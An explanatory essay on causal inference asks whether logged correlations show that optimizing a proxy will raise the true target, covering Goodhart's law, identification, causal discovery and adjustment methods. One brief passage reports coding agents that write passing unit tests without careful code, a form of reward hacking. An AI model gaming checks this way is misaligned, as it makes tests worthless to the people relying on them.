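# Can Logs Alone Show Whether Optimizing a Proxy Will Move the True Target?

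## The question and the causal terms it needs

People who run schools, hospitals, companies and software often cannot measure the outcome they want, the *target*, quickly or cheaply enough to guide their decisions. Instead they optimize a quantity they can measure, the *proxy*, which they usually choose because it rises and falls with the target in old records. Whether raising the proxy will raise the target is a causal question, and the terms for discussing it come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions.

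An app sells yearly subscriptions. In its log, half the users switched reminders on (P=1) and half did not (P=0). Among users with reminders, 80% renewed (V=1), compared with 20% of the rest. The users chose their own settings, so this is an *observational log*, a record of what happened when nobody assigned the proxy or the action at random. A product manager sees the 60-point gap and wonders whether the app should switch reminders on for everyone.

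### Three things "optimizing the proxy" can mean

The manager could leave every setting alone and select the users who already have reminders on, perhaps to forecast revenue. She could set the proxy directly by turning reminders on in every account. Or she could choose another action for its effect on the proxy, such as showing a banner that urges people to turn reminders on.

The correlation supports only selection. If next year's users resemble this year's and choose their settings in the same way, about 80% of the ones she picks will renew, whatever the reason. But that 80% came from people who wanted reminders, and flipping the switch adds people who never did. The banner involves two links, from banner to reminders and from reminders to renewals, and the logs may be enough to determine one but not the other. The banner may also annoy people into leaving, so that it raises the proxy and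 lowers the target even though reminders themselves help (an example of the surrogate paradox).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, states the general version in symbols. A positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference population does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target. Those expectations depend on what each policy would cause, whereas the correlation describes how proxy and target varied together in past outcomes.

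Selection also has a limit, which doesn't show up when the proxy is an on/off switch. Suppose the manager ranked users by how many reminders they had set and selected only those above a rising threshold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies how the expected target changes among the selected cases as such a threshold rises. It can rise to its maximum in the best case or fall to its minimum in the worst. A correlation computed mostly from ordinary users is poor evidence about an account with two hundred reminders a day, which may belong to a software tester.

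### Seeing and doing

The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) distinguishes the question "what is the risk in the treated?" from "what would be the risk if everybody had been treated?" Its example is twenty invented members of Zeus's family. Seven of the thirteen who received a heart transplant died, compared with three of the seven who did not, so transplants look harmful. Because the family is invented, the book can also list how each member would have fared under the other treatment. Ten of the twenty would have died whether all or none had received a transplant, and the recipients' death rate was higher because they were sicker to begin with.

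The app's log gives Pr(V=1 | P=1) = 0.8, the renewal rate among users who happened to have reminders on. The manager needs Pr(V=1 | do(P=1)), the renewal rate if the app switched reminders on for everybody. An *intervention*, written do(P=p), means setting P to p from outside, as opposed to observing cases where P happened to equal p. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, distinguishes seeing (observation), doing (intervention) and imagining. Asking whether a particular user who lapsed would have renewed with reminders on is an example of imagining, and the manager can decide without knowing the answer.

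Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the do-notation a mechanical meaning. Write the world as a set of equations, one for each variable, with the causes on the right-hand side:

- P = f(motivation, other influences on the setting)
- V = g(P, motivation, other influences on renewal)

We compute the effect of do(P=1) by replacing the equation for P with P=1 and leaving g unchanged. Motivation then no longer affects who gets reminders, but it still affects who renews.

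The assumption that g stays the same can fail because administering a treatment may change how people behave, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) warn in *Causal Inference*, a review that compares the field's main frameworks. A reminder that someone asked for may work differently from one that appears uninvited. Hernán and Robins therefore require that the intervention under study match the versions of treatment in the data. The app's log may contain many reminders that users chose but none of the kind the manager is planning.

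### What can lie behind the sixty points

The simplest explanation is that reminders cause renewals. People forget the app, a reminder brings them back, and they find it worth paying for. If that explains the whole gap, turning reminders on for everyone would raise the renewal rate from the current 50% to 80%.

Renewing may instead lead people to switch reminders on, perhaps because the screen that confirms a renewal offers to turn them on. Forcing reminders on would then leave renewals at 50%. Similarly, Pearl points out that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases isn't enough to determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

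Another possibility is that keen users switch reminders on and renew because they mean to use the app. Keenness is then a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. If keenness explains the entire gap, the push again leaves renewals at 50%.

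The last possibility concerns how records enter the log. Suppose the app had 2,500 users, of whom 2,000 had reminders on, and one user in five renewed whatever the setting. Among the users with reminders, 400 would renew and 1,600 would lapse. Now suppose 1,500 of those lapsed users deleted their accounts to stop the notifications, and deletion erased their records. The log would then show 400 renewals and 100 lapses with reminders, and 100 renewals and 400 lapses without, which match the manager's rates of 80% and 20%. Reminders have no effect on renewals here, so promoting them would leave the true rate at 20%. Pearl shows the same effect, known as Berkson's paradox, with two independent coins. Once we learn that at least one landed tails, the outcomes become dependent, because heads on one implies tails on the other.

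Real logs probably reflect several of these at once. Keenness might produce most of the gap while unwanted reminders drive some people away, in which case the push would lower renewals.

### Goodhart's law and its causal variety

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes four mechanisms that Scott Garrabrant had distinguished earlier.

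In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting the highest proxy values also selects for high noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that height is useful information about basketball ability, but a team drafted on height alone will play worse than the usual trend predicts. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, as in the possibly apocryphal story of colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and target. Demski and Garrabrant expect the types to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization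 grows stronger.

The causal type matters most for the manager. It arises when the target causes the proxy, or a third factor causes both, and an intervention changes the proxy by a route that does not pass through the target. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. This failure does not occur when someone only selects cases that already have a high proxy value. For example, choosing among finished algorithms by their test scores avoids it, because the choice does not change how any of them performs.

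Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal cases by the place where the intervention lands, and all of them have counterparts in the app:

| Case | What the app does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Runs a campaign that makes every user keen | Reminders and renewals may both rise, but reminders no longer predict renewals as well |
| Intermediary | Renewing used to take people to the settings page, where they found reminders; the app now shows that page to everyone | Reminders rise, renewals need not |
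| Metric manipulation | Flips the switch itself and touches nothing else | Reminders rise, and the setting stops being informative |

The shared-cause row shows a difference between Manheim and Garrabrant's question and the manager's. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, but that relationship can weaken while the goal improves. They acknowledge this in their example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes scores on two tests less correlated but may leave the students no worse off. The manager wants renewals, even if they become less correlated with the proxy.

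They also consider the case where someone overlooks a shared cause but does not intervene. The proxy can still predict the target, as long as the shared cause keeps varying as before. But among equally keen users, reminders and renewals would not be correlated.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a recent example from software, in which coding agents are told to add unit tests, the small checks that programmers write alongside their code. Tests are correlated with correct code because careful development produces both. But a language model can write passing tests without that care, and then the tests are no assurance that the code is correct.

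### When a log pins down the answer

A causal quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind observed, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value uniquely. In Pearl's formal definition, this means that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for the causal quantity. For the app, the question is whether every model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the 80% and the 20% gives the same value for Pr(V=1 | do(P=1)).

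Without assumptions about why people chose their settings, even a complete log cannot determine what the renewal rate would be if everyone had reminders. The half of users who already have them would still renew at 80%, contributing 40 percentage points to the overall rate. The log doesn't show how the other half would behave with reminders on, so they could contribute anywhere from 0 to 50 points. The overall rate after the change could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Finding the range of answers compatible with the data, when the data can't determine the exact one, is called *partial identification*. Today's rate of 50% falls inside the range, so the log doesn't even show whether the change would help.

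To narrow the range to a point, analysts most often assume *unconfoundedness*, which means that, given what the log recorded, the choice of action is independent of how each action would have turned out. Let V(1) be whether a user would renew with reminders on, V(0) whether the same user would renew with them off, and X whatever the log recorded about the user beforehand. The assumption is that V(0) and V(1) are jointly independent of P given X. Suppose X is how often someone opened the app in the month before choosing a setting. Then among frequent users, those who switched reminders on and those who did not would have renewed at the same rate under the same setting. The assumption fails if some frequent users switched reminders on and renewed because they were planning a year of study, and the log does not record plans. Analysts cannot check the assumption from the log, because they observe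 only one of V(0) and V(1) for each user. It is also called ignorability, exchangeability or "no unmeasured confounding", and *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the field's most common assumptions.

The *propensity* is the probability that the logged system or person would take the action it took. If 90% of frequent users and 10% of occasional users switched reminders on, a frequent user with reminders has a propensity of 0.9, and an occasional user with reminders has a propensity of 0.1. The rule that generates these probabilities, known or unknown, is the *behaviour policy*. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, use the term more narrowly, for the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded characteristics, whether or not the person received it. They proved that if unconfoundedness holds given all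 those characteristics, it also holds given this one number, provided every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

That proviso is called *overlap*. It requires that every action to be evaluated had a nonzero probability of being taken in every relevant kind of case. Owners of old phones that cannot display notifications have a propensity of zero for receiving reminders. If the app's developers now add a text-message version for them, the log has no record of such people receiving reminders, and collecting more records of the same kind will not help.

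### More data and better data

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) explicitly separates identification, which assumes unlimited data, from estimation, which approximates an identified quantity using finite data. With 1,000 users split evenly, the sixty-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. With a million users, the margin shrinks to less than a fifth of a point. But the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the gap between people who chose reminders and people who did not. If keenness produced that gap, the estimate is a precise measure of the effect of keenness. Pearl similarly notes that the influence of prior beliefs on ordinary statistical estimates tends to fade as the sample grows, while the influence of causal assumptions stays substantial at any sample size.

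Overlap matters for both identification and estimation. A propensity of one in a thousand is enough for identification, but a group of 1,000 such users will contain about one person with reminders on, and an average over one person is unreliable. For this reason, *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions*, a set of Oxford course notes, also gives a stricter version, which requires the probability of treatment to be at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

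A record of randomization matters far more than the amount of data. Hernán and Robins show this with a table of twenty patients, in which 9 of the 12 in critical condition and 4 of the 8 others received a transplant. If investigators assigned the transplants by chance, with a probability of 75% for critical patients and 50% for the others, the table identifies the effect on mortality, which is zero. If doctors chose the recipients, the same table is compatible with transplants that help, harm or do nothing, depending on unrecorded risk factors. According to Rosenbaum and Rubin, randomization supplies both a known propensity and the knowledge that the recorded characteristics include everything that both guided the assignment and might relate to the outcome. Outside randomized trials, the propensity is almost always unknown, and analysts have to estimate it from the data.

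Some company logs therefore contain experiments. Suppose an engineer turned reminders on for a random tenth of new accounts last spring, left them off for the rest, and recorded which accounts were in each group. The manager can compare the two groups to learn how forced reminders affect renewals among new users, without running a new experiment. If the engineer had randomized the banner instead, the same comparison would give the banner's effects on reminders and renewals. The manager would need further assumptions to estimate the effect of reminders on renewals, including that the banner influenced renewals only through reminders.

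## Why the same logs can fit opposite answers

The app's log fits at least three complete accounts of how its records arose. Reminders help in one, do nothing in another and do harm in the third. The app's users fall into four groups:

| | Renewed | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders on | 40% | 10% |
| Reminders off | 10% | 40% |

### Three models of one log

In model A, reminders cause renewals. A fair coin toss determines whether each user's reminders are on or off, and a user renews with probability 0.8 if they are on and 0.2 if they are off. So 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of users have reminders and renew, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% have reminders and lapse. The same calculation gives the bottom row.

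In model B, a hidden fair coin U decides whether a user is keen. Keen users renew and the others lapse, whatever their setting, so V=U. Being keen also raises the probability of having reminders on (P=1) from 0.2 to 0.8. Keen users with reminders therefore make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all users, and they all renew. The other users with reminders make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and they all lapse. The remaining users have no reminders: 10% of all users are keen and renew, and 40% are not keen and lapse. The resulting table is the same.

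In model C, the hidden coin determines whether a user likes being reminded, and everyone has the setting they like, so P=U. Users who like reminders get them and renew with probability 0.8. Users who dislike reminders don't get them and renew with probability 0.2. This again gives the table. The model must also specify V for two combinations that never occur in the log. Suppose that users who dislike reminders always lapse if they get them (V=0 when P=1 and U=0), and that users who like reminders always renew even if they lose them (V=1 when P=0 and U=1), perhaps because they put the renewal date in their own calendars.

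To find the effect of reminders in each model, we set P from outside and leave the rule for V alone:

| Model | Renewal rate, all on | Renewal rate, all off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reminders cause renewals | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| B: keenness causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: everyone has the setting they like | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.2 |

Model C is contrived, especially the users who become perfectly loyal when they lose their reminders. But nothing in the log counts against it, because the log contains no users who lost their reminders. If we change one rule, so that people who dislike reminders always renew once they get them, the log stays the same, but the renewal rate with reminders on for everyone becomes 90%. Timestamps don't help either, since in all of these models users could have chosen their settings before renewing.

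More data does not help distinguish the models either. Each of the four cells has the same probability under every model, so any log does too, whether it has ten records or ten billion. Someone who thinks model A is twice as likely as model B before reading the log should still think so afterward.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the app is not a special case. In their hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one for a given system if every model that matches all the system's lower-level probabilities also matches all its higher-level ones. If doing collapsed to seeing, we could answer every question about interventions from a complete log.

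The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse. Models can be treated as points in a space, where two models are the same point if they agree on every question at all three levels. "Almost never" means that the points where any collapse occurs have measure zero, just as a line drawn on a square has zero area. If someone picked a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

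The "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to imagining, because experimental data can sometimes determine the counterfactuals, for example when nothing in the system is random once the experimenter has set a variable. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states in a separate proposition that for every model there is another with the same observational distribution but different causal effects.

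The proof of that step uses tricks similar to those in models B and C. If the variables in the true model influence one another, a rival model can have a single hidden variable drive them all, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. If they don't, a rival can add an influence that never shows up in the log. For instance, suppose treatment and recovery look like two independent fair coin flips. In one of the chapter's models, the treatment is useless and half the patients recover with or without it. In the other, giving it to everyone raises recovery to three quarters, because it would save half of the untreated patients, or a quarter of all patients. So a lack of correlation doesn't prove that an intervention would be useless.

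Under the theorem, at least one interventional question stays open, but others may be answerable from the logs. For example, if every user in the log had reminders on, the log would give the renewal rate with reminders on for everyone, and only the rate without them would be missing. The missing part can be large in larger systems. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which the information gap between observational and interventional answers grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite observational data.

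The theorem rules out causal conclusions from observational data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly reject reading it as a ban on all causal conclusions from such data, and much of their chapter is about when those conclusions are valid. If the manager can assume that nothing influences both reminders and renewals, and that renewing does not affect the setting, models B and C are ruled out and the effect is +0.6. If the log recorded U, comparing users with the same U would reveal model B but not model C, because in model C users with the same U never chose differently.

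Models A and B generate the same records, so someone has to defend the assumption on other grounds. Similarly, Ibeling and Icard prove that even unlimited ideal experiments cannot statistically verify any assumption strong enough to support arbitrary counterfactual conclusions.

### What causal discovery can read off a log

The field of causal discovery tries to work out the direction of cause and effect from assumptions much less specific than "nothing influences both reminders and renewals". It relies mainly on *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

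Suppose the app's log had two more columns: whether the user's phone turns notifications on by default, and whether the user joined through a friend who recommended the reminders. Suppose also that the two are unrelated to each other, that both go with having reminders on, and that neither helps to predict renewal among users with the same reminder setting. The PC algorithm, which Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, illustrate with a graph of the same shape, would proceed as follows:

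1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given others. This leaves phone–reminders, friend–reminders and reminders–renewal.
3. Phone and friend are independent as long as we don't hold reminders fixed. If reminders caused either of them, or passed an influence from one to the other, they would be correlated. So both arrows point into reminders.
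4. If the last arrow ran from renewal to reminders, phone and renewal would be correlated among users with the same setting. They aren't, so it runs from reminders to renewal.

The PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden confounders. A related algorithm, FCI, drops that assumption and would still rule out a confounder of reminders and renewals here. If keenness drove both, then among users with reminders on, those whose phones had switched reminders on by default would tend to be less keen, because they didn't need to be keen to have them on. They would renew less often, so the phone column would help to predict renewal after all. Two extra columns can therefore separate a world like model A from one like model B.

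This reasoning needs two assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. *Faithfulness* means that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. It fails if reminders win back exactly as many subscribers as they drive away, because the log then shows no relationship between two causally linked variables. Exact cancellation has measure zero, but near-cancellation does not, and *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that faithfulness is often nearly violated. In a finite log, a very weak dependence looks like none. Glymour and colleagues add that such methods generally converge on the right answer as the sample grows but offer no error bound at any particular sample size.

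Most logs don't contain such a pattern. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and independence tests cannot distinguish between them. Bareinboim and colleagues give two chains, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X, in which each variable copies the one before it with some chance of error. Both imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and with suitable starting values they produce identical data. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, then when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases in the first chain and 50% in the second.

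With only two correlated variables, there is no third variable to condition on, so independence tests can show only that the two are dependent, which the manager already knew. The app's table also stays the same if we swap reminders and renewals, so no method could infer a causal direction from it.

When variables are continuous, we can sometimes tell from the logs which one causes the other. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If we predict Y from X with a straight line, the errors are equally scattered at every value of X. If we predict X from Y instead, the scatter depends on Y. When Y = 2, X and the noise must both be 1, so the prediction is exact, but when Y = 0, X could be anything from −1 to 1. LiNGAM, a method for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, uses this difference to find the direction. It fails if X and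 the noise are both Gaussian, because the errors then look independent in both directions. The two-variable version also assumes that there is no confounder, and Glymour and colleagues warn that direction is generally hard to recover from variables with only a few possible values.

Methods for inferring cause from observational data have had modest success on real data. Mooij and Peters (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, collected 100 real pairs of variables with a presumed causal direction. One of the best methods got 63% right, give or take 10 points, where guessing would get 50%. Later tests on whole graphs use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method adds false arrows or misses real ones. On 13 real datasets without interventions, *TabCausal* (2026) reports average scores of 0.18 for PC and 0.13 for LiNGAM. A random-regression baseline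 scored higher, at 0.24, although its graphs needed about twice as many corrections. FoundCause, a neural network that Blöbaum and colleagues trained on synthetic causal systems, averaged 0.531 on 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, the best of the 19 methods they compared. Even these scores depend on presumed causal structures that may be wrong. *CausalArena* (2026) found that the ranking of methods on synthetic data did not carry over to real tables, and notes that nobody has independently verified the published graphs for those tables.

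Causal discovery can still help researchers choose experiments. Glymour and colleagues describe a search for genes that affect when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers, using data on 21,326 genes from only 47 samples. Five of the 25 top-ranked genes were already known to matter. Researchers could test nine of the other 20 in viable mutant plants, and four of those nine affected flowering time. Acting on the untested suggestions without experiments would therefore often have been wrong.

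### Rewarding people for the proxy

Organizations often reward people for a proxy rather than setting it directly, and let them decide how to respond. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions, which leads applicants to contribute more. The company gets better engineers if contributing builds skill, but only more contributions from the same engineers if skilled people just tend to contribute more. They say a rule incentivizes improvement if people's response to it raises the target on average, and gaming if it does not.

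"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that designing rules that produce improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Imagine a consultant who is told the distribution of the data and how hard each possible action is for people. She always returns a rule that raises the target, or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose we know that reminders and renewals are directly linked, with no hidden confounder, but not which causes which. We ask her for a rule that raises renewals when users can change their reminder setting effortlessly and changing anything else is too hard to be worthwhile. If she finds one, reminders cause renewals; otherwise, renewals cause reminders. Asking one such question for each link would reveal the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. Observational data can't determine all those directions in general, so no consultant could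 always succeed from a log alone.

The proof assumes that every cause has some setting that raises its effect on average. Miller and colleagues stress that their findings are "not hardness results per se", since causal inference is often feasible with experiments or further assumptions. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) lists later methods that take these routes. Some experiment indirectly while the system runs, and others treat the published rules as a source of outside variation in behaviour.

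Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a proxy can raise the target even when the proxy is only an effect of the target. This happens if people find it easier to change both together than to change the proxy alone. Suppose studying builds skill and skill raises test scores. Scores do not cause skill, but rewarding them can still raise it if studying is part of the easiest way to a higher score. The outcome depends on which actions people take to raise the proxy, and a log from before the reward existed may contain no information about that.

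### Pushing past the logged range

A randomized experiment would distinguish models A, B and C, but it would not show what happens at values of the proxy that nobody has tried. Suppose an experiment assigns users between zero and five reminders a day and finds that renewals rise by 12 points per reminder, from 20% to 80%. The manager then proposes 25 a day. The results fit equally well with renewals staying at 80% beyond five reminders and with renewals falling by 4 points for each extra one, reaching zero at 25.

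Optimization tends to run into this problem because it selects extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it in a simple model where the proxy equals the target plus an independent error, and optimizing means keeping only the top fraction of candidates by proxy score. The candidates may be people, papers or entire plans. For a plan, the target is what the plan would achieve if someone adopted it, so the error is the gap between the plan's proxy score and its causal effect.

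The outcome depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, they soon become vanishingly rare. Under a power law they remain much more common. In all four cases below, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the target's, which makes the correlation between proxy and target about 0.99999:

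| Target | Error | As selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The target keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The target rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | The target rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Proxy and target become negatively correlated, but only at about the top one in four million |

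A candidate scores above a high threshold only if its error is large enough to cover the gap between its true value and the threshold. When errors are exponential, candidates that pass the threshold exceed it by the same amount on average, however large an error they needed, so their ranking above the threshold carries no information about the target. When errors follow a power law, the average excess grows with the error needed, so worse candidates, which need bigger errors, end up at the top. If the target has a thicker tail than the error, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme true values, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the target.

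For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to keep less than about the top half, and with 0.99, less than the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The last row of the table shows that harm can also begin at much stricter selection than this rule suggests, so the correlation alone does not determine where harm begins.

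They also simulated a recommendation algorithm that adapts to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the algorithm has shown. The proxy was the user's satisfaction as predicted by a model that underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy scored 986 on the target, while the best version scored 56,539. The simulation is a toy, but it shows how an error in modelling people's reactions can produce a thick tail.

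The assumption that errors are independent of the target is convenient but often false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops this assumption. In the case they call benign, target and error both follow bell curves and the target varies more than the error. Tightening selection then still raises the target without limit, even though the correlation among the selected cases shrinks to zero.

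They also construct an example with a light-tailed target and a power-law error that tends to be large when the target is small. Selection then drives the target towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the selection threshold eventually divides the expected target by four if the tail exponent is 3, and by sixteen if the tail is lighter, with an exponent of 5. So an analyst who knows how heavy the error's tail is still needs to know how the error depends on the target.

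Logs contain little evidence about the tail of either the target or the error. They often record only the proxy, whose tail mixes the two. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings people have access to neither the target nor the error, and they call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are. Where a log does record the target, analysts can calculate past errors, but only within the range of past cases. Suppose one candidate in a million has an enormous error in its favour. A log of 100,000 candidates has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case its errors will look well-behaved. An optimizer that searches ten million similar candidates will find about ten and rank them at the top.

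## Assumptions under which logs are enough

Analysts who draw causal conclusions from a log usually write their assumptions as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, stresses that the substantive claims lie in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow means assuming that some influence does not exist. Adding an arrow when we are unsure makes the graph easier to believe, but we may no longer be able to determine the effect from the log.

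### Adjusting for recorded causes

Suppose model B is true, but the log now records keenness, U. The graph has arrows from U to reminders and from U to renewals, and perhaps one from reminders to renewals, which is the one the manager cares about. Every keen user renews with or without reminders, and nobody else renews either way. The 60-point gap therefore vanishes within each level of U. To predict renewals under an intervention, we average over the two levels:

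Pr(V=1 | do(P=p)) = Σ_u Pr(V=1 | P=p, U=u) × Pr(U=u)

With reminders on for everyone, this gives a renewal rate of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The raw 80% uses the same two renewal rates with different weights. Of the people who chose reminders, 80% are keen, so the sum is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8.

*Back-door adjustment* requires that the recorded variables block every back-door path from the proxy to the target, and that none of them be an effect of the proxy. A back-door path is a chain of arrows connecting the two that starts with an arrow pointing into the proxy, such as reminders ← keenness → renewals. Pearl notes that this criterion is equivalent to unconfoundedness. The criterion is easier to check, because people can do so on a drawing without considering how users would have behaved under a setting they never had. Back-door adjustment also requires overlap.

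The data cannot refute the graph in this example, because the graph allows links between all three variables and so fits any table. Larger graphs with missing arrows imply independences that can be tested against the data, but those tests can easily miss an unrecorded cause of both reminders and renewals. Back-door adjustment is most credible when software sets the proxy. If the app had switched reminders on at random, with a probability that depended only on how often someone opened it, the frequency of opening would be the only variable to adjust for.

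Adjusting for more columns can make the answer worse. Suppose reminders cause renewals by getting people to open the app in the last week of their subscription. Of the users with reminders, 80% open it that week, compared with 20% of the others. Everyone who opens it that week renews, and no one else does. Last-week opening is then a *mediator*, a step on the path from proxy to target. Reminders make no difference among users who opened the app that week or among those who didn't, so adjusting for this column would give an effect of zero when the true effect is 0.6. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies of disease, warns of the same bias when researchers match people on variables along the causal pathway.

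The three columns in this example have exactly the same distribution as those in model B, with last-week opening in place of keenness. Adjusting for keenness is right and adjusting for last-week opening is wrong, but no statistical test on the columns can distinguish the two cases. The manager has to know that keenness came before the setting and last-week opening came after it.

Adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if it was recorded before the choice being studied. Suppose half the users like to tinker with settings, and they are the only ones who turn reminders on, which they all do. Independently, half the users are committed to their hobby, and all of them renew while nobody else does. Reminders have no effect on renewal, and the raw comparison correctly shows a 50% renewal rate with or without them. Before choosing any settings, users also saw a welcome survey, which was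 filled in by 90% of those with at least one of the two traits and 10% of those with neither. The survey is a *collider*, a common effect of two other variables, so adjusting for it produces Berkson's paradox: among people who filled it in, a non-tinkerer is probably committed. The adjustment makes reminders look harmful, with renewal rates of 50% with them and 66% without.

Epidemiologists long used rules of thumb to choose which variables to adjust for. According to *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999), drawing the causal graph revealed previously unnoticed flaws in those rules in cases with several possible confounders.

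### Following the effect through a mediator

A mediator spoils back-door adjustment, but it can rescue the analysis when nobody recorded the confounder. Pearl calls this the *front-door criterion*. In its graph, the proxy P affects a mediator M, M affects the target V, and a hidden U affects both P and V. It has three conditions. The whole effect of P on V must run through M, nothing may confound P with M, and P must block every back-door path between M and V. Then

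Pr(V=v | do(P=p)) = Σ_m Pr(M=m | P=p) × Σ_p′ Pr(V=v | M=m, P=p′) × Pr(P=p′)

The first factor is the effect of P on M, which we can estimate directly from the log because nothing confounds it. The inner sum is the effect of M on V, which we estimate by adjusting for P. Combining them gives the effect of P on V, so we don't need a record of U.

In Pearl's example, smoking deposits tar in the lungs, the tar causes lung cancer, and a hidden gene might cause both the craving to smoke and the cancer. Critics such as the economist Guido Imbens object that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer, and that smoking may cause cancer by routes other than tar. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) questions how credible the strategy is in practice, and *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes it as virtually absent from the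 social sciences.

The best case for the front-door criterion so far comes from a setting where an algorithm controls the mediator. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, studied 95.6 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers tipped on 20.4% of ordinary rides but on only 8.7% of rides where they had authorized sharing the car for a lower fare. Sharing may reduce tipping, as drivers tended to believe, or frugal people may both authorize sharing more often and tip less. When a passenger authorized sharing, a matching algorithm looked for another passenger going the same way, and it found one for 70% of these rides.

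The published averages allow a rough front-door calculation. When passengers authorized sharing, they tipped on 8.6% of rides that were shared and 9.2% of rides that were not. The effect of authorizing is then about 0.7 × (8.6 − 9.2), or −0.4 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 11.7 points. The full analysis also controls for the fare and for each combination of origin, destination and two-hour time slot, because these influence both matching and tipping. It reaches the same conclusion, that selection explains almost all of the gap.

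The assumptions are plausible here but open to dispute. For instance, holding the fare fixed leaves out any effect of the discount itself on tips. The estimate also applies only to passengers who authorized sharing, since nobody else ever shared. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that making shared rides the default might raise tips on them. Part of any increase would come from moving passengers who tip more generously into shared cars, and a company that tracked tips per shared ride could mistake this for an increase in drivers' income.

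The log cannot be used to test the front-door graph either, because any table of the graph's three variables fits it. Two earlier applications, to job training and early voting, provide a little outside evidence. Bellemare and colleagues report that both came close to existing experimental estimates without matching them exactly, even though the researchers who ran them had admitted that the assumptions did not hold. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) finds that real-data applications are still limited, with some promising ones in epidemiology.

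### What a graph can settle by itself

Back-door and front-door adjustment are special cases of the *do-calculus*, three rules that Pearl introduced for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each rule applies only when the graph passes a test. In simplified form, they are:

1. Drop an observation if, given everything else in the expression, it carries no information about the outcome.
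2. Replace do(Z=z) with the plain observation Z=z if no open back-door path connects Z to the outcome.
3. Drop an intervention if it has no way of affecting the outcome.

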